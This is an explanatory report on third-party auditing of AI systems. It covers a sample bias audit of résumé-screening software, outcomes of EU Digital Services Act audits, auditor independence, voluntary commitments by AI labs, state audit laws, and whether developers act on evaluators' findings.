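> Finding 3 concerns the criterion that an applicant's name must not change the score. Between 4 and 15 May 2026, we submitted 1,200 pairs of résumés for warehouse and nursing jobs to version 4.2 of the screening software. The résumés in each pair differed only in the name, one typically male and one typically female, and we submitted each résumé five times. The résumés with male names scored 0.3 points higher on average, out of 100 (95% interval: −0.1 to 0.7), which is within the one-point margin we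 agreed with the application vendor before testing. We chose not to test names associated with different ethnic groups. We intended to cover 1 January to 30 June 2026, so on 18 May we asked the platform vendor, through the application vendor, for the dates of any changes to the model during that period. The platform vendor declined on 2 June, citing confidentiality. The application vendor's log lists the same model version throughout, but we could not confirm this independently. We conclude that the software met the criterion on the test dates, for the names and jobs we tested, and we reach no conclusion about the rest of the period. This finding lapses on 15 November 2026, or earlier if the model, system prompt or settings change.

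The finding separates the auditor's decision to leave out ethnicity from the gap the platform vendor caused. It doesn't suggest that the vendor secretly changed the model, because the refusal isn't evidence of that. If the software met every other criterion, the overall opinion would probably be qualified. An employer that needs to know about ethnic bias would have to commission another test.

### Audits under the Digital Services Act

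The many audits published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) can be compared with this example. The Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the strictest rules for those that reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU. Each of these must have an independent auditor check at least once a year whether it has met its obligations, such as explaining how it recommends content.

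For each obligation, the auditor can conclude "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". "Positive" means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means the same, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that don't change the conclusion. According to the text of the Act in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, an auditor who can't examine something must explain why, and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. The company then has a month to set out how it will follow the recommendations or justify not doing so.

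These categories do not list a qualified opinion separately, so "negative" can mean a small failure or a complete one. The legend in an audit report published by Google (2025) avoids this ambiguity by separating "negative – except for", which means partial compliance, from "not in compliance".

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the last full count, covering the reports published in 2025 and comparing 23 services. KPMG sells these audits and has carried out several of them, so it has an interest in the audit system's reputation.

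| Result | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Individual obligations: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Individual obligations: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Individual obligations: negative | 11% | 6% |

A few failures can make the overall opinion negative. If an auditor checks 80 obligations, a 6% failure rate means about five failures. A reader who sees only the overall opinion can't tell a company with one late notice from a company that ignores the law.

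Auditors failed companies much more often on specific rules than on vague ones. One rule requires a platform to promptly tell people who report content what it decided and how they can challenge the decision, and 43% of opinions on this rule were negative. Another requires companies to identify the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to public debate. Only 5% of opinions on that rule were negative, while 45% were positive with comments. Companies may be better at assessing risks than at sending notices, but it is also easier to prove that a notice was late than that a risk assessment was poor. The hiring audit avoids this problem by using a one-point margin.

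### Where the auditors reached no conclusion

Auditors could not reach a conclusion in 18% of their opinions about identifying systemic risks. Sometimes evidence was missing, as with several obligations of the fashion retailer Zalando. For Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was that the European Commission was already investigating them, and their auditor issued a disclaimer, meaning that it gave no overall opinion. X was also under investigation, but KPMG found that X's auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. It did so even though all its opinions on individual obligations were favourable.

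*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces the disclaimers to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. In many cases, the group advises auditors not to give an opinion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. Its stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about their liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

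The group's reason is weak, because an auditor could report what their own evidence shows and add that the Commission may know more. Instead, auditors withhold their opinion where the public has most reason to want one. Albert notes that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel doubts whether the law allows these disclaimers, and that the Commission had not formally addressed the question by December 2025.

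X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, ignored the guidance. FTI was the only auditor in the first round to give negative opinions on the management of systemic risks. In one case, X told FTI that it had assessed the risks of its use of data, but never produced the assessment. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation among other reasons, and hired BDO for the next audit. BDO followed the group's guidance and gave no opinion on the obligations under investigation.

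Albert presents X's change of auditor as a sign that companies can replace an inconvenient auditor. The timing supports that reading, but X may have had other reasons, and 17 of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports kept their auditors. In January 2026 the Commission opened a new investigation of X. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes it as covering risk assessment, mitigation and independent auditing. The investigation focuses on X's AI tool Grok, so it isn't necessarily a response to the change of auditor.

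Albert found that most first-round auditors checked whether a company had documented its procedures, not whether the procedures reduced any risk, and that the reports were vague about methods and evidence. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) points out that the benchmarks often came from the platforms. *DSA Audits*, also from DSA Observatory, compares how auditors of eight platforms reported on the duty to let influencers label paid content, and finds large differences in what they documented. An outsider therefore can't safely conclude that a platform with a better audit opinion has better labels.

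Companies are still publishing the 2026 reports. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026), a first look at them, reports that the auditor FTI found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub argues that site-wide age checks would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected this argument. FTI kept Pornhub as a client after a negative finding, but Pornhub still refuses to introduce the checks.

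### Who chooses, pays and approves the auditor

Under the DSA, the company chooses and pays its own auditor. The official audit rules on EUR-Lex also let it hire several auditors if the work needs different expertise. The Act limits the resulting conflicts of interest, but a company can still choose the firm it expects to be most lenient. Auditors can't provide related consulting for a year before or after the audit, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

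There are good reasons to let the auditee pay. The company that profits from the system bears the cost, and audits don't have to wait for a public budget. The company can also share confidential records more easily under a contract with the auditor. If the employer had to pay for every audit of the hiring software, small employers would probably go without audits.

The main alternative is for somebody else to hire the auditors. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, suggests that government AI safety institutes and civil society groups could hire evaluation companies and decide what they test. The evaluators would then be ordinary businesses with less of a mission. Leicht worries that evaluators now have reasons to favour dramatic demonstrations of dangerous abilities, which attract press coverage. A separate client could ask for less dramatic tests, but its money might run out or come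 with political conditions.

Funding from outside the developer doesn't guarantee independence either. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards. Developers did 68% of them internally, and in some cases they funded the outside organisations that evaluated their models. The rest of the funding came largely from a small group of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. An evaluator that depends on one foundation might be as reluctant to upset it as a developer-funded evaluator is to upset the developer. The study covers only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclosed.

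A compromise is for the vendor to handle payment but not choose the auditor. Suppose an audit of the hiring software costs $60,000 and the application vendor has 300 customers. The vendor could add $200 to each customer's yearly bill and let a committee of customers choose the auditor and the criteria. The vendor then couldn't dismiss an auditor for a bad result. The customers might also prefer a lenient audit, since an adverse opinion could expose them to lawsuits. The committee should therefore include somebody who represents applicants.

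No general licence exists for auditing AI. An accounting firm's licence doesn't show that it can test a language model, and a machine learning laboratory may know little about handling evidence or conflicts of interest. Until there is a licence, the employer has to check the auditor's past work and ask whether the auditor does other business with either vendor.

The auditee may also influence what the public reads. DSA audit reports are public, but companies can remove confidential information before publication. Brundage and colleagues found that public reporting of outside audits of frontier models is inconsistent and comes mostly through the developers' own system cards. The contract for the hiring audit should therefore let the auditor publish the criteria, conclusions and scope limitations, even if the evidence stays confidential.

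### What the largest AI companies have promised

In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on AI safety. In December they agreed on the first deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor, set up its own safety monitoring team, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
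| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying |

The pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and still have no findings a year later. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force.

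Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what makes them independent or how they should handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. An auditor might even assess controls it helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and would benefit from rules favouring accredited firms. The criticism is still fair, because the DSA audits show how much results can depend on which auditor a company picks.

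The auditors could in principle learn a great deal. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, including internal systems, documents and staff, usually while working in the developer's offices. The evaluation organisation METR carried out the first such assessment of a frontier developer in March 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators. However, *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of their science.

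### State laws and federal proposals

Three states passed laws on AI auditors in 2026. The middle column below is based on *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports such audits and commented on the wording of the Illinois bill.

| Law | What it requires | How it could help an auditor of the hiring software |
|---|---|---|
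| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, with rules on access, keeping records and publication | A published report on the developer of the underlying model |
| California SB 813 | A state agency must convene groups to write standards and procedures for auditors | Standards to follow, once they exist |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must join a state register before offering or conducting AI audits | A public list for employers to check, though the auditor may also have to register |
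| Virginia HB 797 | A state commission must recommend how to license auditors | Nothing yet |

Congress has passed no equivalent. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, each of which would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, so developers would no longer choose their evaluators. The MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards for evaluators to test against.

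### How much this helps with a product built on those models

Most of these measures concern severe dangers, such as the catastrophic risks that the Illinois law requires developers to manage, rather than bias in hiring. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects people.

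The audits might still help with evidence that only the platform vendor has. If an outside auditor confirmed that a developer tests and announces every change to its model, the hiring auditor could rely more on the version shown in the log. The hiring auditor would first have to check the scope and dates of the outside auditor's report, as with any assurance report.

Many application vendors also get their models from companies that did not sign the accord, such as Amazon and Microsoft, which host models for other businesses. If an application vendor uses a signatory's model through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud, the signatory's audit might not cover the servers that produce the scores.

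The European Commission added ChatGPT to the DSA's list of very large search engines in August 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026). Services that joined the list in 2024 published their first audit reports in 2025, so a report on ChatGPT might appear in 2027. It would cover the service offered to the public, but hiring software normally uses OpenAI's programming interface.

Desai describes a new commercial scheme that may be more relevant. The scheme, from the American accountants' institute and a company called AIUC, combines a SOC 2 examination with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter. If the application vendor joined, its customers would get evidence about the product itself, but the employer would still have to check whether any of the tests involved résumés.

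### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Even a good audit report may not lead to any change. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that developers responded to outside evaluations. The researchers collected 449 reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dated March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 findings as adverse because each concerned an identifiable model or developer and might amount to a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

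The researchers found no adequate public response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. An adequate response had to be specific and proportionate to the risk, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The researchers found some effect on government policy for only 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and just one case involved binding action.

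The 86% counts a developer as not responding even if it fixed a fault quietly or had already found it, so the figure may overstate the share of problems that companies ignored. If developers had quietly fixed half of the 154 findings that got no response, they would have dealt with 102 of the 179, or 57%. Nobody outside the companies knows the real figure, which is a problem because customers can't rely on repairs they can't confirm. The first author, Stephen Casper, also led the paper that called black-box access insufficient, and has long advocated stronger outside scrutiny.

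Most of these evaluators could not require a response to their findings. The Belfer researchers compare them with oversight bodies in fields such as medicine, transport and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. The DSA's written replies are one such procedure, but X's reply to FTI shows that a company can use its reply to refuse a recommendation.

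An employer has more leverage over its supplier, because it can stop paying. For each failure in the hiring audit, the report should name the company that can fix it, set a deadline, and specify the test that would show the problem is gone. If the system had failed the name test, the employer could have stopped using the scores the same day while the application vendor rewrote its system prompt. The auditor would then have repeated the test with new pairs of résumés, in case the fix worked only for the old ones.
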